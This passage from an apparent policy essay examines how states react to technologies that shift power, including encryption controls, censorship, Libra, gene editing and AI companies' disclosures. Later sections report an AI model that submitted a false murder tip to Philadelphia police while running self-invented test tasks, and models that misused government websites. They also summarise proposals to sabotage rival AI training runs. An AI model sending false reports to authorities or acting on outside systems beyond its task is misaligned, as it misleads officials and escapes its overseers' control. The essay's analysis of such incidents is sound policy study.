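| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the other chip check that the block was valid |

The chip encrypted the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Police who had recorded a call would use the shared key to read the serial number, then take it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one part of the chip's own key, and the police needed both parts to rebuild it. They could then decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving out the block, a chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

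Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. As Blaze (2011) explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the receiving chip didn't have the sender's own key, so it couldn't verify that the locked session key was genuine. It could test only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The NSA's strong cipher would still protect the call, but the police couldn't use the block to decrypt it.

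The flaw made the front page of the New York Times. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the chip still achieved its basic aim of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who didn't tamper with the chip, but the criminals the government most wanted to wiretap had the strongest reason to tamper with it.

Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Almost every written comment the standards agency received opposed it. A store of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies. Users also had to pay for hardware when software could do the job for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on the chip.

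The plan fits the takeover view much better than the blocking view. The government wanted Americans to have a stronger cipher than DES, provided it could decrypt their messages. It left other ciphers legal at home and relied on its buying power and an exemption from export rules. These are the tools described in work on soft nationalisation, but they failed in this case.

### Code as a munition

American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. By the mid-1990s most software with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the munitions list. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many guesses to break as a 40-bit one. Companies were reluctant to make a weak version for export and a strong one for Americans, and in Blaze's view the threat of prosecution was enough to keep strong encryption out of mainstream products.

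The rule had much less effect on individuals who gave their software away. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. A friend copied it to computer bulletin boards, according to The Independent, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and by the end anyone in the world could get the program. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, as the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports. The prosecutor gave no reason and insisted that the law hadn't changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

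Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, along with a paper and plain-English instructions. The department replied that all three were munitions. After Bernstein sued in 1995, it conceded that the paper was not. By 1996 the rules let people export a program printed in a book but not the same program on a floppy disk.

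In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) wrote for a divided appeals court that the export rules on encryption were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the rules had to set clear limits on officials' power to refuse a licence, and they set almost none. Officials could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, could refer a case to the president with no deadline, and faced no review by the courts.

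The ruling didn't remain in force, although many accounts treat it as the end of the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. As in the hydrogen bomb case, the government avoided a final ruling on whether it could forbid publication.

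The rules of January 2000 were much looser. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set out the main changes:

| Export | New rule |
|---|---|
| Any product, to a foreign company or individual | No licence, usually after a one-time technical review |
| Widely sold "retail" products | The same, and foreign governments could buy them too |
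| Other products, to a foreign government | Licence still necessary |
| Free, public source code | No review, but the exporter had to send officials the code or its web address |
| Anything, to seven states that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism | No change |

The remaining licence requirement for foreign governments suggests that officials still cared about the NSA's traditional targets, but they had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from everyone else. The commerce secretary, William Daley, said the policy adjusted the rules to the market in which American companies had to compete. Officials also promised to respond if the European Union freed its own exports. Foreign competition had led to tighter control over nuclear technology, but it gave the government a reason to relax its control over encryption, because other countries could supply ciphers as good as America's.

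The NSA kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, that covertly influenced the design of commercial products to make them easier to break. Police adapted as well. Blaze cites official figures for 2010 showing that investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But this was before encryption became standard on phones and messaging apps, so the figures are of little use in judging the present dispute.

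### Apple and message scanning

Britain has returned to the idea of guaranteed access. A 2016 law lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to keep the ability to hand over users' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection makes this impossible for iCloud backups because it stores their keys only on users' devices. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after receiving such a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

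The British government first argued that even the existence of Apple's legal challenge must stay secret, but the tribunal rejected that argument in April 2025 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, at least for Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026, and a judgment of 19 November 2026 confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027.

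The government cites public danger, saying it needs access to catch terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals. But a spokesperson also told Martin that such decisions must lie with "democratically elected governments and independent judges", not company boardrooms. This second argument is about who holds power, and it would apply even if few criminals used the feature. The two motives are hard to separate because either would lead to the same notice.

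The European Union has taken a less strict approach. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. Critics called it "Chat Control". In July 2026 the European Parliament voted to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the temporary scanning rules (*EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, Euronews, 2026). Those rules let companies scan other messages voluntarily, and the EU then extended them until 2028 (*EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, Euronews, 2026).

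*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that negotiators have also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described a remaining dispute over whether companies may choose to scan all users or must scan only suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported that a sixth round of talks ended without agreement on private chats. The next round is due on 8 December.

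Part of the difference may come from procedure rather than motive. With a judge's approval, a British minister can send a secret notice under an existing law. The EU needs a public agreement between its Parliament and its member governments, so opponents of scanning have far more chances to stop it.

### Why Washington left the internet alone

The US government encouraged the open internet, even though it also spread information that governments couldn't easily control. In its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the White House said private companies should lead and asked governments to keep any laws minimal, predictable and simple. It also asked them to recognise that the internet differed from broadcasting and telephones, and to treat electronic commerce as global.

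The White House had practical reasons for restraint. American companies were ahead, so open markets abroad would mostly benefit them. The White House would also have found it awkward to ask other governments for a tariff-free internet while adding restrictions at home. In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The policy also fits Frieden and Silve's model, since the internet raised the return on much of the capital Americans already owned.

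But the same White House framework made an exception for encryption by supporting "key recovery", a successor to key escrow. Officials thought the internet would make the country richer without much weakening the state, but they didn't think the same of encryption.

Congress did regulate the internet in one important way, through liability rules that left the technology itself alone. A 1996 law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. For copyright, a 1998 law made protection depend on removing infringing material after a complaint. Websites have removed huge amounts of material under the copyright rule without any official having to look for it.

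### Autocrats who expand the internet

Autocrats have more to fear from the internet than democratic leaders do, because it can help their opponents organise. In *The Digital Divide*, Milner (2006) examined whether this fear slowed the internet's spread, using data on roughly 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. Democracies adopted the internet faster, after adjustment for other economic, technological, political and social differences. Milner's explanation is that groups who expect to lose from the internet try to block it, and that autocratic institutions make this easier.

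Rød and Weidmann's *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015) examined which autocracies expanded internet access between 1993 and 2010. Regimes that tried hardest to prevent independent public debate were more likely to expand access. This seems to contradict the blocking view, at least in its simple form, since these regimes had the most to lose from free discussion. The study also found no sign that the internet made autocracies more democratic.

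The two results are compatible because autocracies as a group can lag behind democracies even if the strictest censors among them expand their networks fastest. The studies also cover different periods. By the 2000s governments had learned to filter and monitor the internet, and a ruler who can do that may gain from a technology that would otherwise help the opposition. But neither study could assign regimes or censorship at random, so a third factor, such as how capable a state is, could explain why the same governments both censor and build networks.

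*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines which social media posts China's censors choose to remove. The researchers collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors had time to read them, then checked later which had disappeared. Censors had deleted about 13% of the roughly 3.7 million posts in the main sample, which covered 85 topics in the first half of 2011. The researchers then identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

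Deletions rose sharply when a burst of posts concerned a protest or another event that could draw crowds, but rose little when the posts criticised government policy, even harshly. During events that could draw crowds, censors removed posts that supported the government about as often as posts that attacked it. After the Fukushima accident, they also removed a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but it had sent people rushing to the shops.

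When researchers compare existing posts, those about protests might differ from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, submitted 1,200 posts with randomly assigned content, and tracked which ones were censored. They also set up their own social media site and had Chinese firms install the usual censorship software. The experiment confirmed that posts about real events that could bring out crowds were more likely to be censored, whether they supported or opposed the government.

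This evidence of motive is unusually direct. A ban on a whole technology removes its dangers and its political uses together, so it doesn't show which of them the government objected to. When a censor deletes some posts and keeps others, the technology, the website and the readers are the same, and the choice shows what the censor objects to. Officials object to people's ability to act together, even in support of the government, rather than to criticism itself, because a crowd that gathers once can gather again for another purpose.

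The pattern may not be as clear as this suggests. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that the government had invited much of the tolerated criticism in public consultations. The posts also date from before late 2013, when Chinese courts became able to jail people for false rumours reposted 500 times. And the government may not always prevent crowds to keep power, since a panic over salt can hurt people. The deletion of praise for the government is still hard to explain any other way.

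China can censor at this scale because it holds websites responsible for what their users post. Some sites employed up to 1,000 censors of their own, according to King and colleagues. Governments without such a system can take the cruder step of ordering network operators to cut people off. In *Emboldened Offenders, Endangered Communities* (2025), the digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, followed by protests, and some governments cut access to stop students cheating in exams.

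Shutdowns are usually local or temporary because businesses and officials need the internet too. A government that orders one accepts a few days of lost output when coordination among its opponents is most dangerous. The replacement-effect model allows only a yes-or-no choice, so it doesn't account for such limited shutdowns. India's high count shows that elected governments also order them.

### Facebook's currency

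In June 2019 Facebook, which had about 2.4 billion monthly users, announced a digital currency called Libra. A group of companies in Geneva would run it and back it with a basket of national currencies and government debt. No earlier digital currency had started with so many potential users. If people in a country with high inflation moved their savings into Libra, their central bank would lose much of its influence over interest rates and lending.

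France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said in September that Libra could not go ahead on European soil because it threatened states' monetary sovereignty. Few officials have so openly described a private technology as a threat to state power. Other officials emphasised money laundering, financial instability and Facebook's poor record on privacy.

Political and regulatory pressure stopped Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, without any country outlawing the software. In October 2019 two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they joined the project, regulators would look closely at all of their payment business. All three left within days. Facebook's group dropped its plan to back Libra with a basket of currencies, renamed the project Diem and tried to launch a dollar-only version through a regulated American bank. The group sold its assets in January 2022, after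 its chief executive, Stuart Levey, concluded from talks with federal regulators that the project couldn't move ahead.

Monetary sovereignty can explain the first reaction but not the last, since a dollar token issued by an American bank would hardly have threatened the dollar. By 2021 American regulators were more worried about a run on the token and about one company combining a huge social network with a payment system. They may also have distrusted Facebook. In July 2025 Congress accepted the technology but was still worried about who controlled it. It legalised private dollar tokens under licence, but required a committee of senior officials to agree unanimously before a large company outside finance could issue one.

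### What a state can get hold of

American officials failed whenever they tried to stop an idea or a free program from spreading. The secrecy orders of 1978 were lifted within months, and the investigation of Zimmermann had no visible effect. Governments had much more success with companies. Export licences helped keep strong encryption out of mass-market products for years, pressure on three payment firms badly weakened Libra, and a notice to Apple led it to stop offering a feature to new users in Britain. Officials could threaten a company's sales, licences and staff, but they could not do the same to thousands of strangers who had already copied a program.

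Even the successful measures have mostly affected ordinary users. A British criminal who wants an encrypted backup can find other software, and a determined Chinese reader can often get around the filters. Control through companies is therefore poorly suited to stopping the few most dangerous people, such as terrorists. It works much better for keeping most citizens from organising, because a protest needs large numbers and most people use whatever comes with their phone.

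This record fits Frieden and Silve's expectation that bans work badly on things that are easy to copy and hide. But the American government also had to contend with the First Amendment, a free press and a software industry that wanted to export, while China's government did not. It's therefore unclear whether the American bans failed because of copying or because of the courts.

Tools for evading censorship could help separate the effect of easy copying from the effect of the courts, because anyone can copy them and some governments ban them without much interference from judges. If such a government could keep their use rare after app stores and network operators stopped helping it, easy copying would matter less than the American cases suggest. If use spread even though people were imprisoned for it, copying alone would be enough to defeat a ban.

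## Does developers' secrecy make governments harsher?

The developers of a new technology usually know far more about it than officials do. When a developer withholds information, officials have to guess what it is and why the developer is hiding it. An argument from economics explains why they might assume the worst, and one from the study of war explains why they might act before they are sure.

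### Inference from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be revealing. Their main examples were sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to developers who know how dangerous their product is.

Suppose the danger of developers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can prove its product's figure or stay silent, but can't lie. If everyone stays silent, officials judge each product at the average, 50, so every developer whose product is below 50 gains by disclosing its figure. Once those developers disclose, officials know the remaining products are between 50 and 100 and judge them at 75. Developers with products between 50 and 75 then disclose too, which raises the estimate for the rest to 87.5. This continues until only the developers of the most dangerous products have no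 reason to disclose.

The argument assumes that developers know how dangerous their products are and can prove it without harming themselves. In practice, some don't know, and others can't prove anything without giving away a trade secret. Developers of dangerous products can hide among them by staying silent too. The table shows where the process stops if a given share of developers has to stay silent for reasons unrelated to danger.

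| Share who have to stay silent | Danger that officials assume in a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 20% | 69 |
| 50% | 59 |

In the last row, developers with a danger above 59 choose silence because officials will think them safer than they are. This hurts developers who stay silent for innocent reasons, because officials treat them as if their danger were 59 when it averages 50.

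People are also less suspicious of withheld information than they should be. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), volunteers played a game in pairs. One player saw a secret number and could reveal or withhold it, but couldn't lie. The other then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the players who withheld numbers correctly predicted how guessers would respond.

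A government has investigators and can order a company to answer questions, so it should do better than the volunteers. The result still suggests that officials may give a silent company the benefit of the doubt until they catch one hiding something. After that, they may distrust the whole industry. Outsiders who can't tell careful firms from reckless ones tend to want rules for all of them, as in the *Regulation and Distrust* model.

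### Acting before the danger is certain

States sometimes attack a rival because they fear what it will be able to do later. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that secrecy makes such wars likely. If a state can see its rival start a weapons programme, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, which gives the rival good reason not to start. If the rival might finish the weapons unnoticed, it may be tempted to try, and the state may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

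Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival's project turned out to be a weapon, and 20 units by stopping the project. Stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of a weapon is above 20%. The state leaves alone an open project that it thinks has a 5% chance of being a weapon, because the expected loss is 5 units. It stops an opaque project that it thinks has a 25% chance, even though three out of four such projects are harmless.

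The state would do even better if it could inspect the opaque project. With a perfect inspection, it would need to act only a quarter of the time, at an average loss of 5 instead of 20. An inspection is therefore worth up to 15 to the state, and a harmless developer should welcome one. This suggests that secrecy should usually lead to demands for access before anything harsher. But openness protects only developers who are harmless or willing to stop. A state that sees a rival openly building a weapon has more reason to attack than a state that only suspects it.

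Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War but failed to convince other countries that it had. It hid a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995, and no inspectors worked in the country between the end of 1998 and November 2002. President George W. Bush argued in October 2002 that America could not wait for final proof, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

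But uncertainty only partly explains the invasion of Iraq. Inspectors had been back in the country for over three months by March 2003 and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Continuing the inspections would have cost much less than a war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. American intelligence agencies had also reported that Iraq did have chemical and biological weapons. As a result, many officials thought they were acting on knowledge rather than a one-in-four chance.

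South Africa, by contrast, admitted in 1993 that it had once had nuclear weapons, and it gave inspectors wide access to its sites and records. The inspectors accepted its account. Openness clearly helped, but South Africa was also ending its isolation at the time, and no great power was looking for a reason to attack it.

Uncertainty can also make states more patient. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises models of war in which states know in advance how the balance of power will shift. When states have to estimate future shifts from past and present strength, war is still possible but less likely. A state that recognises that a rival's sudden gain may not last has less reason to attack at once. Secrecy can therefore discourage an attack when it hides how far a rival will pull ahead, even though doubt about whether the rival is building a weapon can encourage one.

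Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of preventive action to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system would endanger other states whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. The possible measures escalate from spying to secretly degrading a training run, launching open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, bombing the data centre and, finally, a wider conflict.

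Openness protects a project less when the state loses little by sabotaging it. If the state loses 4 instead of 20 by launching a hidden cyberattack, it will attack any project it rates above 4%, including the open one at 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attack might pass for an ordinary fault. They want rivals to allow inspections so that states can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its code.

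They also argue that spying on most AI companies would take only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. If so, foreign intelligence services may know much more about these companies than the public does, leaving less uncertainty that could provoke an attack. But their argument is a forecast, and the history of the atomic bomb is a better guide to how states respond to a secret project.

### Bohr, Churchill and Stalin

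The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the Manhattan Project, thought that secrecy between allies would start an arms race. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, without sharing the design. He thought early disclosure would make it easier to agree on international control after the war.

Churchill met Bohr in May and was unimpressed. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders rejected Bohr's idea and agreed that someone should check that he wasn't leaking information to the Soviet Union. Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". They treated Bohr harshly even though he had asked for openness, gone through official channels and told British intelligence about an invitation from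 a Soviet physicist.

The secrecy didn't hide the bomb project from Stalin. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and told Stalin in a letter. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow an account of the British work. The Soviet Union set up a bomb laboratory in 1943. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 about a new weapon of unusual force, without saying that it was atomic, Stalin already knew about the project.

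The timing of the Soviet atomic programme doesn't fit well with the idea that Western secrecy caused it. Stalin knew about the Western bomb project for years but kept his own effort fairly small. He made it a top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima, so the weapon's power seems to have mattered more than its concealment. If Western leaders had talked frankly with him in 1944, he might have been less suspicious, but he would probably still have wanted a bomb.

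### The first gene-edited babies

Governments have more ways to respond when the secretive developer is one of their own citizens. In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child was born later. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising the births as a milestone for Chinese science, then took it down as scientists around the world condemned the experiment.

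Investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had deliberately avoided supervision and that his ethics approval was forged. Chinese guidelines had ruled out pregnancies from gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. A year later China changed its criminal law, and anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal now risks up to seven years in prison.

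The new law applies to open and secretive researchers alike, which makes sense if officials had concluded that they couldn't rely on scientists to come forward. But secrecy is only one possible cause of the law, since He had also exposed healthy children to unknown risks and embarrassed the government abroad.

A Russian case helps separate these causes. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, openly told the journal *Nature* that he wanted to implant gene-edited embryos too. He said he would seek official approval. That October the Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he didn't go ahead. He kept his job and faced no prosecution.

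Secrecy may explain why one scientist went to prison and the other got a public refusal, but it can't explain why the governments opposed the procedure, since both did. Its effect on the punishment is also uncertain, because Rebrikov's openness gave officials a chance to stop him before any babies were born. If he had announced the births of edited children, Russia might have punished him as well.

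### Uber and London's licence

The taxi company Uber hid its activities from its regulators. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed a tool called Greyball, which Uber had used in several cities where its service was restricted or illegal. Uber looked for signs that a customer was an inspector, such as opening the app near a government office or paying with a card from a police credit union. The app then showed these customers imaginary cars, or drivers cancelled on them.

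In September 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates, carried out background checks and explained its Greyball tool. Uber denied using the tool to avoid inspectors in London. The authority objected partly because it couldn't rely on what the company told it.

The response softened once Uber became more open. Uber kept operating while it appealed. It changed its leadership and promised to report regularly to the authority, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence. A government that mainly feared Uber's power would have had little reason to accept this outcome.

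London's transport regulator refused Uber a licence again in November 2019. By then it described Uber as transparent and productive to deal with, but unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. A court restored the licence in 2020. The regulator had therefore refused the licence both with and without a dispute over concealment, which suggests that a serious enough danger to passengers was sufficient grounds by itself.

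Greyball also shows why a company might choose secrecy. Avoiding inspectors in its early years helped Uber become too popular to ban easily. By the time the newspaper exposed Greyball, Uber had millions of customers, and more than half a million people signed a petition against London's first refusal.

### What AI companies withhold

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form as though it were a person who might know something about the case. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

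The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. As far as the public record shows, the company didn't know during those 72 days that it had anything to disclose. Police can't easily tell whether a company is unaware of an incident or hiding it, and they may reasonably hold the company responsible in either case.

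The police response was stern in tone but mild in practice. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a demand for stronger safeguards to keep such incidents from affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge". The department met the company the day after it learned of the tip and announced no penalty. Anthropic had also shut down the testing process that caused the incident. The late notice clearly angered the police, but this incident was small and can't show what would happen after a hidden accident that hurt someone.

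When Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it withheld the names of the organisations whose websites the models had misused, some of which were American government agencies. Anthropic said that the organisations had asked for this and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. It still briefed the White House and notified each agency. This kind of secrecy is unlikely to provoke officials, because they know what happened and may have asked for the names to be withheld.

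A company's secrecy about its own research is more likely to worry governments. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

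This was a change from earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted. The two assessments addressed different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive in general. The pace of AI research may just be a more sensitive subject.

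Anthropic's redactions are poor grounds for inferring that the withheld evidence was unfavorable. A company with reassuring evidence would normally want to publish it, but publishing would also have shown Anthropic's methods to competitors. In addition, METR had seen the evidence, thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. An outside examiner who can state conclusions freely provides some of the proof that publication would, and can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

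Anthropic's explanation might still increase a government's interest. Evidence that could speed up an American competitor could also speed up a Chinese one, so officials may want to see it and keep everyone else from seeing it. A good commercial reason for secrecy can also remove officials' suspicion that a company is hiding a danger without removing their suspicion that it is gaining power. Cotra described a scenario of this kind, in which a company gains a decisive lead by keeping its best system to itself.

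In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took a very different approach to a discovery that mattered to national security. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

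Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This responded to the danger without restricting the companies. In the 1970s the agency had tried to keep academics from publishing work on ciphers, but the two companies withheld theirs without any public order to do so.

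The comparison with the police tip favours early disclosure, but the cases differ in more than timing. The companies brought officials information that might help them protect American networks and break into foreign ones. It's also too early to know how the government will eventually respond. Officials now know that private firms can make such discoveries, and they may decide that they can't rely on the firms to report the next one voluntarily.

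### When openness brings control

In ordinary regulation, admitting a fault often leads to milder treatment. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied American companies that reported their own violations of environmental law. Regulators shifted their attention away from these companies, which then complied better than before, so the leniency seems to have been sensible. But companies chose whether to report, so those that did may already have been more careful. The finding also may not apply to developers of technologies that could shift power, because a government may see them as rivals in a way that it wouldn't see a polluting factory.

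Developers of more powerful technologies have often brought on government control by being open about their work. Publicity about the Asilomar biologists' warnings led to a local moratorium and a Senate bill. Officials restrained Keith Brueckner and George Davida after they told the government about their work on laser fusion and encryption, respectively. Philip Zimmermann, by contrast, released his encryption program without asking anyone and was never charged.

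Anyone could read Zimmermann's program, so he wasn't secretive in the usual sense, but he gave officials no chance to intervene before it spread. Brueckner and Davida seem to have come under government control because they told the government about their work while it could still stop them. Developers who want to avoid restrictions can draw the unwelcome lesson that they should release their work before telling the government, so a government that wants early warnings has to avoid punishing the people who give them.

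Frank warnings have had the same effect in AI. Anthropic itself disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Amodei credits with much of the change in American policy. If someone else had discovered those abilities, the company might have faced a harsher reaction, but it might also have faced none for some time.

Secrecy can postpone a response for decades. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about twenty years, despite the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Secrecy can also work within a government. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began asking about a huge plant in Washington State, built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The secretary of war asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did.

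### Comparing open and secret projects

Studies of famous cases exaggerate how dangerous secrecy is for a developer, because historians can study only the secrets that somebody discovered. Imagine 100 secret projects and 100 open ones, all equally dangerous. Officials discover 10 of the secret projects and punish 9 of them, and they restrict 40 of the open ones. Among the known cases, officials act against 90% of secret projects and 40% of open ones. But if we include the 90 undiscovered projects, they act against only 9% of secret projects.

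These invented numbers illustrate how discovery can make officials much harsher towards a developer even when secrecy makes the developer less likely to face any restriction at all. The evidence from He Jiankui and Uber is mostly about how officials react to discovery, and there is almost none on how often secrecy succeeds.

Governments also hide their own actions, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Britain tried to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, and a company under a similar order elsewhere might not be able to disclose the order. Some secret projects that seem to have escaped control may have received an undisclosed order.

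To settle the question, researchers would need a list of projects chosen without regard to whether they became scandals. For older technologies, they could build one from archives, which record programmes that stayed secret for decades. They would then match open and secret projects that were similarly dangerous, similarly useful to a challenger or a foreign rival, and at the same stage when officials learned of them. The best secret cases would be those that officials discovered by chance, such as in a routine audit, rather than through an accident, because a project exposed by an accident has usually done more harm than its open counterpart.

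If officials then punished the secret projects more severely, secrecy would be the likely reason. If they treated both groups alike, the danger or power of the technology would explain the harshness that people now attribute to secrecy. Within a few years, researchers could run a smaller version of this test by comparing the penalties for AI incidents that did about the same harm, some reported to officials by the company responsible and others by the victims.

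## The United States government and the AI companies

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order fits the view that governments respond to danger. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, to encourage American companies to build faster. But his officials soon began to intervene, and by the summer of 2026 they had tried to cut one leading developer off from much of its business and had told it who could not use its best models.

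### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By August 2025 Anthropic had a clearance for top-secret work and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The relationship later broke down, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the resulting case. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened, and neither side disputed most of her account.

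Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks. It had always forbidden the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked the model, and it couldn't switch the model off.

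In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

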